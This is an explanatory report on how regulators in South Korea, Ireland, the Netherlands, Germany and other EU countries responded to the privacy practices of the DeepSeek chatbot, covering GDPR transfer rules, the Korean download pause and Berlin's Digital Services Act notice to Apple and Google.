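# How privacy regulators in South Korea, Ireland, the Netherlands and Germany treated DeepSeek

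## DeepSeek's data in China and the first European inquiries

DeepSeek is a chatbot made by Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, a Chinese company founded in 2023. It is free to use through a website and a phone app, and whatever a user types goes to the company's servers in China. The company also publishes the models that power the chatbot, which anyone can download and run on their own machines without sending data to DeepSeek. The privacy dispute that began in January 2025 was almost entirely about the chatbot service, not the downloadable models.

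DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering, on 20 January 2025, according to Silicon Republic. By 27 January, investors' alarm at a cheap Chinese rival to ChatGPT had caused the chipmaker Nvidia to lose nearly $589 billion of market value in a day. DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US store within days of the release, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later*, a survey of regulators' responses by Christakis and Raj (2026). Poland's Personal Data Protection Office (2025) put worldwide downloads in the first two weeks at 3.6 million.

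DeepSeek's privacy policy in force at the end of January, as quoted by the technology site BGR, stated that the company kept user data on "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China" for "as long as necessary". The data included account details such as email addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth, along with prompts, audio, uploaded files and chat histories. BGR's quotation contradicts the law professor Théodore Christakis's later statement that this early policy did not mention where the data would be stored. Christakis and Raj report that the policy also covered "keystroke patterns and rhythms", though DeepSeek later told South Korean investigators that it had never collected such data.

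DeepSeek (2025) published a revised policy on 14 February. It says the company collects IP addresses, device identifiers, log data, location data and what users type. The company uses prompts and logs to train its models. It shares data with service providers and other firms in its corporate group, and may pass data to law enforcement agencies and public authorities if it believes in good faith that it needs to. Much of this is similar to the policies of American chatbots. European regulators were worried mainly about the link to China. The Polish office, for example, pointed to the Chinese government's extensive powers to access personal data, without the guarantees that European law provides.

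### How EU law applies to a company with no EU office

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, can bind a company that has no office, staff or servers in Europe. Article 3(2) covers companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay, or that monitor their behaviour there. For a company to count as offering goods or services, there must be evidence that it intends to serve people in the EU, and a website that is merely accessible there is not enough. Language is a common form of evidence. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) relied on it in DeepSeek's case because the app had a German description in the Apple and Google stores and people could use it in German.

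A company subject to the GDPR must meet its conditions for sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The simplest basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. China has no such decision, so Article 46 requires appropriate safeguards, most often standard contract clauses that bind the recipient to European rules, along with enforceable rights and effective legal remedies for the people concerned. Since the EU Court of Justice's 2020 *Schrems II* ruling, a company relying on these clauses must also check whether the destination country's law would undermine them. This is difficult for China because a contract between two companies does not bind its government. Regulators interpret the exceptions narrowly, such as the one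 for users who give explicit consent after being warned of the risks.

These transfer rules may not cover DeepSeek's main flow of data, although most of the regulators' statements suggest that they do. Christakis, in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, argues that they do not. A transfer in the legal sense needs one organisation that is subject to the GDPR and passes the data on, and another outside the European Economic Area that receives it. A DeepSeek user in Lyon sends prompts straight to the company in China, with no European company in between, and the user is not an exporter. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives a very similar example in its guidelines and concludes that the GDPR's transfer chapter "does not apply".

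Even so, DeepSeek would still need a legal basis for using the data, and would have to inform users properly and keep their data secure. Christakis thinks the security duty in Article 32 is the better ground for objecting to storage in China, and Italy's regulator did cite it. His argument seems right for the prompt on its way from the phone to the server. It is weaker for what happens next, because DeepSeek's own policy provides for sharing data with service providers and group companies, and handing data to a separate company in China can be a transfer even when the company handing it over is itself outside Europe. DeepSeek's February policy allows for both readings, describing the flow to China as either "a direct provision" by the user or a transfer. The distinction matters mainly when a regulator has to name the rule that DeepSeek broke, as Berlin's commissioner later did.

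The last rule determines which authorities can investigate a company. Each EU country has a data protection authority, an independent public body that enforces the GDPR on its own territory. If a company has offices in the EU, the one-stop shop applies: the authority in the country of its main establishment, roughly its European headquarters, leads on cross-border cases, and the others work through it. DeepSeek has no establishment in the EU and therefore no lead authority, so each national authority could act against it in its own country, but none was responsible for acting on behalf of the others.

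Some accounts say instead that all the authorities could take up the matter because DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU. Marco Scialdone of the consumer organisation Euroconsumers gave this reason to Andrews in *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*. Article 27 requires companies in DeepSeek's position to appoint a representative as a local contact for users and regulators. But a representative does not count as an establishment, so DeepSeek still had no lead authority after it appointed one in late May 2025.

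In practice the arrangement let complainants choose their regulator. Euroconsumers complained to Italy's authority first, Scialdone said, because it had acted against AI companies before and would probably take the case. The complaint covered the legal basis for processing, how long DeepSeek kept data, how users could have it deleted, and the treatment of minors, according to *DeepSeek's ascension catches the eye of international regulators*, published by the IAPP, the professional association for people who work in privacy. Other consumer and digital rights groups went to the authorities in Belgium, Greece, Portugal and Spain within a week. An authority has to handle a complaint it receives, but the GDPR requires it to investigate only "to the extent appropriate", which gives it a lot of discretion.

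On 30 January 2025, Italy's authority, the Garante, took the strongest measure by prohibiting DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. The company had replied a day earlier that it had never entered the Italian market and that the GDPR did not apply to it, but the Garante rejected that answer because the website was still serving people in Italy. Christakis found the ban still in force a year later.

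### Ireland's letter

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is usually the most important privacy regulator for big technology companies because so many have their European headquarters in Dublin. DeepSeek does not, and CADE's *Irish regulator wants answers from DeepSeek on data practices* gives this as the reason the DPC had to approach the company directly. The DPC did so on 29 January 2025, less than 24 hours after the Garante had sent its own questions, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *DeepSeek racing ahead with innovation leaving data protection compliance in the dust* (2025).

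The DPC told Irish Legal News, in *DeepSeek now in sights of EU data protection watchdogs*, that it had written to DeepSeek "requesting information" about its processing of data on people in Ireland. The request concerned only a country of about five million people, whereas the DPC acts for users across the EU when it deals with a company headquartered in Dublin. The Journal's *How worried should we be about AI chatbots using our data?* called the same letter a "warning letter", which sounds sterner than the DPC's own description.

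A letter of this kind takes little effort and accuses nobody. The regulator can use the answers to decide whether to go further, or do nothing with them. An inquiry under section 110 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, by contrast, is meant to establish whether a company has infringed the law. It leads to a formal decision, with fines or orders if the DPC finds an infringement. The DPC has opened such inquiries into the use of Europeans' posts on X to train the Grok chatbot and into the online retailer SHEIN's transfers of data to China. Its inquiry into TikTok's transfers to China ended in May 2025 with fines of €530 million.

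X, SHEIN and TikTok all have Irish companies that the DPC can investigate and fine. For DeepSeek, the DPC had only a postal address in China, and the company was telling Italy's regulator that same day that European law did not apply to it. The GDPR lets an authority order a company to hand over information, but such an order would be hard to enforce in Hangzhou.

On 29 January 2026, exactly a year after the DPC sent the letter, Christakis and Raj wrote that they had found no public information about any follow-up. They found no published reply from DeepSeek, no decision by the DPC and no notice that it had closed the matter. It is not known whether DeepSeek answered, or how fully.

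### The Dutch warning

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), spoke to the public instead. Its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, cited "serious concerns" about DeepSeek's privacy policy and how the company appeared to handle personal data. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog warns about uploading info to DeepSeek* (2025) reported his warning that someone who uploads a CV to the chatbot, for example, may be putting its personal data on a server in China, and that the same applies to every question they type.

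Wolfsen also told users that they could themselves be liable if they uploaded other people's data without permission. That probably overstates the risk for private individuals, since the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but it is a fair warning for a recruiter who uploads applicants' CVs to the app at work.

In a statement that Security Management's *Privacywaakhond AP waarschuwt voor chatbot DeepSeek* reproduces at length from the Dutch broadcaster NOS, the AP also announced a broader investigation into the channelling of personal data to China, partly because of its concerns about DeepSeek. It asked whether "DeepSeek and other Chinese companies" met the conditions for sending Europeans' data abroad, but did not announce a separate case against DeepSeek. Techzine's *Dutch regulator warns of privacy risks DeepSeek, launches investigation* also describes a "broader investigation",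 and DutchNews reported research into apps that would include DeepSeek's compliance. Reuters instead reported that the AP would investigate DeepSeek's data collection practices.

The date varies too. DutchNews gives Monday 3 February, but Reuters was already reporting the warning on the Friday before, 31 January.

Under the GDPR, an authority can formally warn a company that the processing it plans is likely to break the law. Wolfsen's warning was addressed to users instead. It imposed no duty on DeepSeek and could work only as far as people heard it and changed what they typed. There are no figures on whether Dutch users did. The government did take notice, and soon afterwards it banned civil servants from using the app, as DutchNews' *DeepSeek banned from civil servants’ computers over spy concerns* (2025) reported.

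There is little public information about the broader investigation. A January 2026 Reuters overview, published in Insurance Journal as *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026), mentions the launch but no result, and the Dutch entry in Christakis and Raj's survey stops at February 2025.

### The other authorities and the European Data Protection Board

Other European authorities mostly responded much as the Irish and Dutch ones had. France's authority, the CNIL, announced on 30 January that its AI department was analysing the chatbot and that it would question the company about how the system worked and what risks it posed. The Reuters overview a year later includes no further developments in France. Croatia's authority also asked for information. In Belgium, the consumer group Testachats filed a complaint. Lewis Silkin reports that the authority then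 opened an investigation, but the safer account is from Christakis and Raj, who say only that the authority confirmed receiving the complaint and declined to give details.

*DeepSeek and data protection* (2025), published by Luxembourg's authority, the CNPD, on 3 February, is unusually frank about the enforcement problem. Because DeepSeek had no establishment or representative in the EU, the CNPD thought it "uncertain" whether the company would cooperate with regulators at all, and warned that users would find it difficult, if not impossible, to exercise their rights. Its advice never to enter personal or confidential data in the online chatbot makes sense. But the CNPD also told people to avoid installing the DeepSeek model in any IT environment because of the risk of data leaks, which confuses the online chatbot with the model itself. As Christakis points out, a model running on an organisation's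 own servers sends no prompts to China. It can have security flaws, but those are a separate reason for caution.

Lithuania went a little further than the Dutch. On 11 February its State Data Protection Inspectorate, in *The SDPI recommends exercising caution when using the DeepSeek app* (2025), urged residents not to use the app, or at least to think carefully before entering sensitive data about themselves or anyone else. It cited the lack of clear information about how DeepSeek processed data and the possibility that institutions in a third country could access it. The inspectorate stressed that companies outside the EU must comply with the GDPR when they serve EU residents, but said it was "not entirely clear" whether DeepSeek did.

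The EDPB would also discuss DeepSeek at its meeting that day, according to the Lithuanian notice. With no lead authority, the EDPB was the obvious place to agree on a common approach. On 12 February, the EDPB (2025) announced two organisational changes. It was extending its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general, and it would set up a "quick response team" for urgent and sensitive matters. The announcement does not mention DeepSeek. Insurance Journal's *DeepSeek May Face Further Regulatory Actions, EU Privacy Watchdog Says* (2025) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters by email that several authorities had already started actions against the company and more might follow. The original task force, from April 2023, existed to help authorities cooperate and exchange information about enforcement. Its wider remit did not give it the power to order DeepSeek to do anything, and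 each authority still had to decide for itself.

Two weeks later, most of the authorities were waiting. Andrews questioned them for the IAPP and had ten responses by 26 February. Their actions on DeepSeek ranged from watching for updates from fellow regulators to warning the public, and she counted Italy's Garante among the few with an active investigation. Limited capacity is part of the reason. An adviser at the Lithuanian inspectorate told her that it was "not feasible to track every new AI product on the market". Vincenzo Tiani of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, said much the same about authorities in general. He thought they had to rely partly on consumer groups and the press to tell them where to look.

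Greece was another exception. The Hellenic DPA opened an investigation on its own initiative in early February, after the digital rights group Homo Digitalis requested one. According to Christakis, Greek enforcement action compelled DeepSeek to appoint its EU representative in late May, about four months after the Italian ban. This is the clearest case of a European authority getting DeepSeek to change its conduct.

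DeepSeek also changed its privacy policy. The version of 14 February, two weeks after the first letters, has a section for European users that gives a legal basis for each use of their data and states that the servers are in China. Christakis and Raj link the rewrite to the European interventions. The timing is consistent with that, though South Korea's regulator was pressing DeepSeek over its policy in the same weeks. By December 2025 European users could also opt out of having their data used for training. But Christakis found that DeepSeek was still collecting Europeans' data directly into China, offered them no storage in Europe, and had not explained what access the Chinese authorities might have. He also doubts that European authorities can check whether DeepSeek honours the opt-out.

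## South Korea's pause on new downloads and how it ended

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), also started with a letter, but it got far more from DeepSeek than Ireland did. DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea on 15 January 2025. On 31 January, two days after the Irish letter, the PIPC wrote to the company's headquarters in China. According to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Raises Security Concerns Over DeepSeek... Official Inquiry Sent to Chinese Headquarters*, it asked who was responsible for the data, what DeepSeek collected and why, how it used and stored the data, and whether it shared any of it.

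While it waited for DeepSeek's answers, the PIPC studied the company's privacy policy and terms of use. It also worked with specialist institutions to run the chatbot in a test setup and analyse the data it sent out, which could reveal transfers to other companies that a policy or reply might leave out. The PIPC tried to reach DeepSeek through a Korean data protection office in Beijing and was in touch with the British, French and Irish regulators. At a briefing on 7 February, it stressed that these checks were not yet an official investigation. It said a reply usually took about two weeks, with more rounds of questions after that.

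DeepSeek appointed a local agent on 10 February. It also admitted to the PIPC that it had given too little thought to Korean law when it launched its service worldwide, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025). Christakis and Raj date the admission to 31 January, but that was the day the PIPC sent its questions. DeepSeek's response to the PIPC was far more cooperative than its reply to Italy.

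By mid-February the PIPC had confirmed faults in the privacy policy and in the way the app communicated with other companies. It expected these to take considerable time to fix, so it recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app before fixing it. DeepSeek agreed, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Korean stores at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February. The PIPC announced the pause on Monday 17 February.

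### Whether the pause was an order

Some accounts call the pause an order. OECD's *South Korea blocks AI chatbot DeepSeek over data privacy concerns* (2025), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, states that the PIPC "ordered a temporary block on downloads". It also states that France restricted DeepSeek, although the French authority had only announced plans to ask questions.

According to the PIPC, DeepSeek paused downloads on its advice. In April, Nam Seok, the head of its investigation bureau, said the suspension was "not due to any disposition by the PIPC" and that DeepSeek had stopped downloads voluntarily after recognising its own shortcomings, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. His account makes the pause sound more spontaneous than it was, since the PIPC had announced in February that it recommended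 the pause. The fairest description is that DeepSeek withdrew the app on the regulator's advice, knowing that the regulator could open a formal investigation.

The PIPC had not ordered the pause, so it had no order to lift. Nam said DeepSeek could decide when to bring the app back.

The pause was also narrower than a full ban. It stopped new downloads from the app stores, but the website stayed open and the app kept working for people who already had it. Nam advised those users to delete the app or avoid entering personal information in it, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). Some Korean ministries separately blocked DeepSeek on their own networks.

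### What the inspection found

During the pause, the PIPC carried out a preliminary inspection. The Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), South Korea's privacy law, allows this before any formal investigation when a company's handling of data seems especially risky. An earlier inspection of six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had taken about five months. The PIPC published its findings on DeepSeek on 24 April, just over nine weeks after announcing the pause. South Korea was the first country to publish the results of an investigation into the chatbot, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

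The most serious finding was that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking the users or mentioning it in its privacy policy. PIPA generally requires a company to tell users and get their consent before sending their data overseas, or to have equivalent safeguards, according to an opinion piece published by the IAPP. A company may also have another firm process or store data abroad without consent if this is necessary for its contract with the user and disclosed in its privacy policy. Nam said that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, but that DeepSeek had failed to inform users or get their permission.

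This finding is easier to defend than much of the European criticism. Prompts that users send directly to DeepSeek may not count as a transfer under the GDPR, but the PIPC had found that DeepSeek was passing data on to other companies.

One of those companies was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud provider affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. DeepSeek had sent it the text of users' prompts and information about their devices, networks and apps. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud services to fix security weaknesses and improve the interface. It added that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance and would not use the data for marketing, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The PIPC replied that fixing security weaknesses and improving the interface did not require sending Volcano users' prompts.

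DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano on 10 April, almost eight weeks after the pause began. (Asia Business Daily gives 10 March, but Radio Free Asia, Korea JoongAng Daily, and Christakis and Raj give 10 April.) The pause kept the number of app users from growing, but existing users could still chat, so it did not protect them from the practice the PIPC objected to most.

The PIPC also found that DeepSeek trained its models on prompts without giving users a way to refuse, and that the privacy policy did not explain this properly. DeepSeek added an opt-out on 17 March. The policy was available only in Chinese and English, and it lacked details that Korean law requires, such as how the company destroys data and whom to contact about privacy. DeepSeek submitted a Korean version on 28 March. It also removed the clause about keystroke patterns, which it said it had written before deciding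 what data to collect.

DeepSeek's terms excluded children under 14, but the company didn't check users' ages at sign-up. During the inspection, it added an age check and fixed several security weaknesses, including problems with access to its development systems. By the time the PIPC published its findings, DeepSeek had already dealt with many of them.

### The estimate of 1.5 million users

Radio Free Asia reported that DeepSeek may have improperly sent the data of about 1.5 million South Koreans abroad. It attributed the estimate to the PIPC and linked it to a figure of about 50,000 daily users during the month before the pause. Multiplying 50,000 by 30 days gives 1.5 million, but this counts each person once for every day they used the app. If the same 50,000 people had used it every day, the number of people affected would be 50,000.

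The PIPC does not seem to have emphasized the number. Nam had said in February that the commission had no estimate of DeepSeek's Korean users. The detailed reports of the April briefing by Asia Business Daily and Korea JoongAng Daily include no user count, and neither does the summary of the PIPC's official statement in MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025).

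The calculation looks doubtful given an estimate by the research firm Wiseapp Retail, cited by Associated Press, that DeepSeek had about 1.2 million smartphone users in the fourth week of January alone. Each of them must have used the app on at least one day, so that week accounts for at least 1.2 million user-days. If the total for the month was 1.5 million, at most 300,000 are left for the other 24 days, or about 12,500 users a day. That is hard to believe for an app then second only to ChatGPT in the country, so at least one of the two figures is probably wrong. More than a million people may still have been affected, but the 1.5 million figure is not good evidence for it.

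### What the recommendations required

The PIPC ended the inspection with recommendations rather than orders, but under Article 63-2 of PIPA, a recommendation that a company accepts has the same legal effect as a corrective order. Prighter's *Preliminary Fact-Finding Inspections* reproduces the article. (Prighter is the compliance firm whose Vienna company later became DeepSeek's EU representative.) If the PIPC finds a violation, it may recommend a correction, and the company has 10 days to say whether it accepts. If the company refuses, or accepts and then fails to act, the PIPC can open a formal investigation.

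This applies to "correction" recommendations, which the PIPC issues for clear violations. The PIPC makes "improvement" recommendations when a violation is less clear but it still wants a change. DeepSeek received three correction recommendations and four improvement recommendations, and had 60 days to report on all of them. The PIPC planned at least two follow-up checks.

| Recommendation | Kind | Position when the app returned |
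|---|---|---|
| Establish a legal basis for sending data abroad | Correction | New Korean terms named four foreign recipients and let users refuse the transfer |
| Destroy the prompts already sent to Volcano | Correction | The PIPC had not verified this |
| Publish the privacy policy in Korean | Correction | Done |
| Follow South Korea's stricter privacy guidelines for AI services | Improvement | DeepSeek had agreed to follow them |
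| Check for data from children under 14 and destroy it | Improvement | DeepSeek stated that it did not actively collect such data |
| Improve security across its systems | Improvement | DeepSeek had repaired some known weaknesses |
| Appoint a domestic representative | Improvement | DeepSeek had had a local agent since 10 February |

The last recommendation is puzzling, because DeepSeek had already told the PIPC about its agent in February. Korea JoongAng Daily calls it a request for "a proper local representative", so the first appointment may not have satisfied the PIPC.

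DeepSeek published its Korean policy on 28 April and the app returned to both stores, 72 days after leaving them. Christakis and Raj write that the company accepted the PIPC's recommendations and notified it the same day, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* says it accepted them only "partially". The article does not name any recommendation that DeepSeek rejected. It describes the changes visible in the new policy and quotes an official who said that the PIPC could confirm the deletion of the Volcano prompts only after receiving the relevant materials. "Partially" therefore seems to refer to how much DeepSeek had done by that day rather than to any refusal.

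Two of DeepSeek's responses were weaker than what the PIPC had asked for. Asked to search for data that children had already entered, DeepSeek stated that it does not actively collect children's data. It also gave users a right to refuse transfers instead of asking for their consent beforehand, which suggests that it was relying on PIPA's exception for disclosed transfers that a contract requires. That may well be lawful, but users have to read the policy and object.

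### Fast fixes, but no fine

Less than three months after its first letter, the PIPC had got DeepSeek to add an opt-out from training, an age check and a Korean privacy policy, list the foreign companies receiving data, and stop sending prompts to Volcano. No European authority got a comparable set of changes in that time. The PIPC also used the case to draw up a checklist for foreign companies planning to launch in South Korea, according to GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek’s Privacy Practices* (2025).

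Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek cooperated because the PIPC had a record of tough enforcement, because South Korea's rules on local representatives made the company easier to hold to account, and because DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. The first reason is plausible. In January 2025 the PIPC had fined the payment service Kakao Pay and ordered the Chinese company Alipay to destroy a scoring model it had built with Kakao Pay users' data. But DeepSeek also took only a week to obey the Greek authority's order to appoint an EU representative. DeepSeek may respond better to a short list of concrete tasks than to a broad argument about whether its service is lawful.

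The main objection is that DeepSeek still stored data in China, which was the central issue for European regulators. The PIPC asked for a legal basis for sending data abroad but did not ask DeepSeek to stop sending it. Three of the four recipients listed in the new Korean policy were in China, and Christakis and Raj found that DeepSeek's general policy, as updated in December 2025, still provided for storage there. Korean users gained more information and some choice, but neither protects their data from the Chinese authorities once it is in China.

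The PIPC did not fine DeepSeek either. Reports of the April decision mention no fine, and Article 63-2 provides only for recommendations. According to Lee (2025), in *DeepSeek's data practices trigger regulatory action in South Korea*, the PIPC was holding back a formal investigation or "other measures" in case DeepSeek refused. It had fined other companies for similar conduct, including the online retailer AliExpress, which it fined 1.97 billion won (roughly $1.4 million) in July 2024 for passing Korean shoppers' details to sellers abroad without telling them. DeepSeek's main penalty was 72 days without new app downloads. That was probably reasonable in return for quick changes, but it also means that a company can launch before it complies and lose little by doing so.

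The approach also depends on whether the changes last, and there is little public evidence on this. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea* (2025), an entry in a database of digital regulation, marks the case as concluded on 27 November 2025 and refers to "corrective implementation". But it bases this on the final round of a government competition for examples of good administration. The PIPC apparently presented its own work there, so the entry is weak evidence that DeepSeek had done everything it promised.

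Two weeks later the PIPC announced that organisations had carried out, or submitted plans for, 103 of the 108 measures due in the first half of 2025. DeepSeek's 60 days ended in late June, so its measures should be in that total, but Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) does not name the company. Neither source mentions whether Volcano's copies of the prompts still exist.

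In 2025 the PIPC assessed the privacy policies of 50 services, including AI chatbots, Digital Today reported. It later followed up with companies that had done poorly, and on 9 September 2026 it recommended improvements to five of them. DeepSeek was included because it had answered Korean users' privacy enquiries in Chinese, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). More than a year after DeepSeek published its policy in Korean, users who wrote in to exercise the rights it describes could still get a reply they could not read. The Korean AI company Wrtn Technologies, also among the five, did worse by not answering at all.

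## Berlin's request that Apple and Google block the app

Like the South Korean regulator, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, first asked DeepSeek to fix the problems itself, but she had less success. On 6 May 2025, eight days after the app returned to the Korean stores, her office asked the company to stop transferring users' data to China, meet the GDPR's conditions for such transfers, or withdraw its app from the German app stores. DeepSeek did none of these.

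DeepSeek ignored the request, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Apple, Google Told DeepSeek App Is Illegal in Germany* (2025). The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht*, its annual report for 2025, says DeepSeek refused it. The two probably had some exchange, because Kamp, the commissioner, said that DeepSeek had failed to give her office "convincing evidence" that it protected the data.

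On 27 June, Kamp's office asked Apple and Google to block the app in Germany, notifying them that it was illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms must handle illegal material. The notices went to Apple Distribution International and Google Ireland, which operate the two app stores. Kamp had coordinated the step with the commissioners of the German states of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen. She had also informed the Federal Network Agency, which enforces the DSA in Germany.

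Some reports misreported the request as a German order to remove the app. JURIST's *Germany data commissioner orders Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek* (2025) does so in its headline and calls Kamp "Germany's data protection commissioner". Germany has a federal commissioner, but each of the 16 states also has its own authority, and Kamp heads Berlin's. In 2025 she also chaired the conference of all these authorities, which may have added to the confusion, but only the three other states joined her in the DeepSeek case. She did not order the companies to remove the app. As the JURIST article goes on to explain, Apple and Google had to review the notice and decide for themselves.

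### The legal argument

Kamp first argues that the GDPR applies to DeepSeek because it offers its app in German to people in Germany, which is hard to dispute. No one disputes that China lacks an adequacy decision, so DeepSeek needed appropriate safeguards to transfer any data there.

Kamp said that DeepSeek had not shown that it had such safeguards, and she gave two reasons for doubting that it could. Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access personal data held by Chinese companies, and DeepSeek's users have no enforceable rights or effective legal remedies in China like those the EU guarantees. She concluded that the transfers breached Article 46(1) of the GDPR.

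The GDPR requires companies to demonstrate that they comply, so Kamp could rely on DeepSeek's failure to produce convincing evidence. She did not have to prove that any Chinese official had read a German user's prompts.

Berlin's argument also depends on DeepSeek transferring data in the legal sense. Christakis says that no such transfer takes place when users send prompts directly to China. *From Transfers to Takedowns*, the Cross-Border Data Forum's summary of his article on the case, therefore describes the Berlin claim as being on "thin ice".

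His objection applies to only part of the claim, because Kamp's office also objected to DeepSeek passing users' data on to Chinese processors, companies that handle data on its behalf. According to the annual report, which is more precise on this point than the June press release, DeepSeek could not prove an adequate level of protection when it passed data to these processors. Passing the data on can count as a transfer even if the user's own prompt does not. Neither Berlin document names the processors, though the South Korean inspection had already identified one, Volcano.

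Kamp's claim probably holds, but only in a narrower form than "DeepSeek illegally transfers data to China" suggests. On that narrower reading, if DeepSeek stopped using outside processors and kept everything on its own servers in China, the Article 46 problem might disappear even though the Chinese authorities would have as much access as before. Christakis's preferred ground, the duty to keep data secure, is closer to what the regulators were worried about.

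### How an Article 16 notice works

Article 16 of the DSA requires hosting services of every size to give people an electronic way to report specific items they consider illegal. App stores are hosting services because they store and distribute software that other companies supply.

The DSA defines illegal content broadly, as any information that breaches EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity", whatever the subject. The examples in its preamble include the sharing of private images without consent, the sale of counterfeit goods, and services that infringe consumer protection law. Under this definition, an app can be illegal content because of what its operator does with users' data, even if nothing in the app's code or store description is unlawful. Kamp's reading fits the wording, but it stretches a procedure that people mostly use for content such as hate speech and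 counterfeit goods. heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores* called a block on these grounds a novelty.

An app store that receives a notice must confirm receipt, assess the claim, and tell the sender what it has decided and how to contest the decision. It can remove the app, restrict it or leave it alone. If it removes the app, it must normally give the developer a statement of reasons, and the developer can complain. DeepSeek could therefore have contested the removal if Apple or Google had agreed with Kamp.

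Anyone can send a notice under Article 16 of the DSA. The notice from Kamp's office had the same legal form as a complaint from a member of the public, though the office's expertise gave the stores good reason to take its view seriously. Article 9 covers binding orders from authorities to act against specific illegal content. A company cannot refuse such an order simply because it disagrees.

A notice has some force because it may affect the store's liability. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for illegal content that it does not know about. Once it knows, it loses this protection unless it acts quickly to remove the content or block access. Under Article 16(3), a notice gives the service this knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".

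That condition is a serious problem for Berlin. Kamp's office wrote that its notice explained in detail why the transfers broke European law. But to agree, Apple and Google would have had to assess Chinese law on government access, DeepSeek's contracts with its processors, and the disputed meaning of "transfer". They could reasonably reply that the DSA does not expect them to carry out such an examination. Even if a store lost its protection, a claimant would still need another law that made the store responsible for DeepSeek's conduct.

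The EU Court of Justice's *Russmedia* ruling of December 2025 has made the legal position of hosting services less certain. The case concerned an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court held that the marketplace was itself responsible under the GDPR for the personal data in the advertisement and could not rely on the liability protection for hosts. Tech Policy Press' *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech* predicts that national courts will be much more willing to accept such arguments when someone frames a complaint about online content as a GDPR claim.

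The ruling probably does little to support Berlin's case. The Romanian advertisement contained the woman's data, but DeepSeek's app store page contains no user's prompts. Kamp objects to processing that happens after the download, between the user's phone and DeepSeek's servers. Apple and Google do not control that processing.

### The powers Kamp did not use

The GDPR gave Kamp stronger powers against DeepSeek itself. An authority can issue warnings and reprimands, order a company to change what it does, limit or ban its processing, suspend transfers to a third country, and impose fines. After DeepSeek refused to withdraw, Kamp could still have fined it or formally banned the transfers. Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back* wrongly describes pressure on Google and Apple as the only option left.

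Her press release and annual report do not explain why she did neither. Her reported reason for not imposing a fine was that she could not enforce it in China. This is a fair assessment, because DeepSeek has no European subsidiary whose assets an authority could seize. Several European authorities have struggled to collect fines from Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no EU office. DeepSeek had appointed an EU representative by the time of the notices, so Berlin could have delivered a decision in Europe, but that would not have made the company pay.

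In September 2026, the EDPB announced draft guidelines on when authorities should impose fines. The guidelines set out five steps, with a strong presumption in favour of a fine for any infringement that is not minor. In the last step, however, the authority considers whether a fine would be effective, proportionate and dissuasive in the particular case. An authority in Kamp's position could argue that a fine nobody can collect is not effective, though it might equally argue that a large unpaid fine still deters other companies.

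The reasons for not issuing a formal ban are weaker. Italy's authority had already issued one within days. A ban from Berlin would have been a binding decision that DeepSeek could challenge in court, though it might have been just as hard to enforce against the company. If DeepSeek had lost or let the deadline to challenge it pass, Apple and Google would have had much less room to treat the illegality as an open question. Without a ban, Kamp was asking them to rely on her office's legal opinion.

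Berlin's office enforces privacy law in only one state, so it probably could not have banned DeepSeek from serving users in Munich or Hamburg. A notice has no such limit, because anyone can send one, and a store that accepted it could block the app across Germany. This may be partly why the office chose a notice over a ban.

### Apple's and Google's refusals

Both companies declined to block the app. The annual report does not give their reasons, so it is unclear whether they disputed the GDPR breach, denied that it made the app illegal content, or thought a private company should not have to decide.

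Kamp's office announced in the same report that it would now complain under Article 20 of the DSA, which requires online platforms to run an internal complaints system for people whose content they restrict or whose notices they reject. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, which platforms cannot fully automate. Apple and Google would therefore have to look at Berlin's case again, but they would be reviewing their own decisions. The office planned to explain again why it considers the transfers unlawful.

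If the complaint failed, the office could go to dispute settlement under Article 21. National regulators certify independent bodies to hear disputes about platforms' decisions. Platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith, but the bodies cannot impose a binding settlement. Apple and Google could therefore lose and still keep DeepSeek in their stores, since nobody can compel a block at the notice, complaint or dispute settlement stage.

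| Step | Who decides | Is the result binding on the store? | Position in Berlin's case |
|---|---|---|---|
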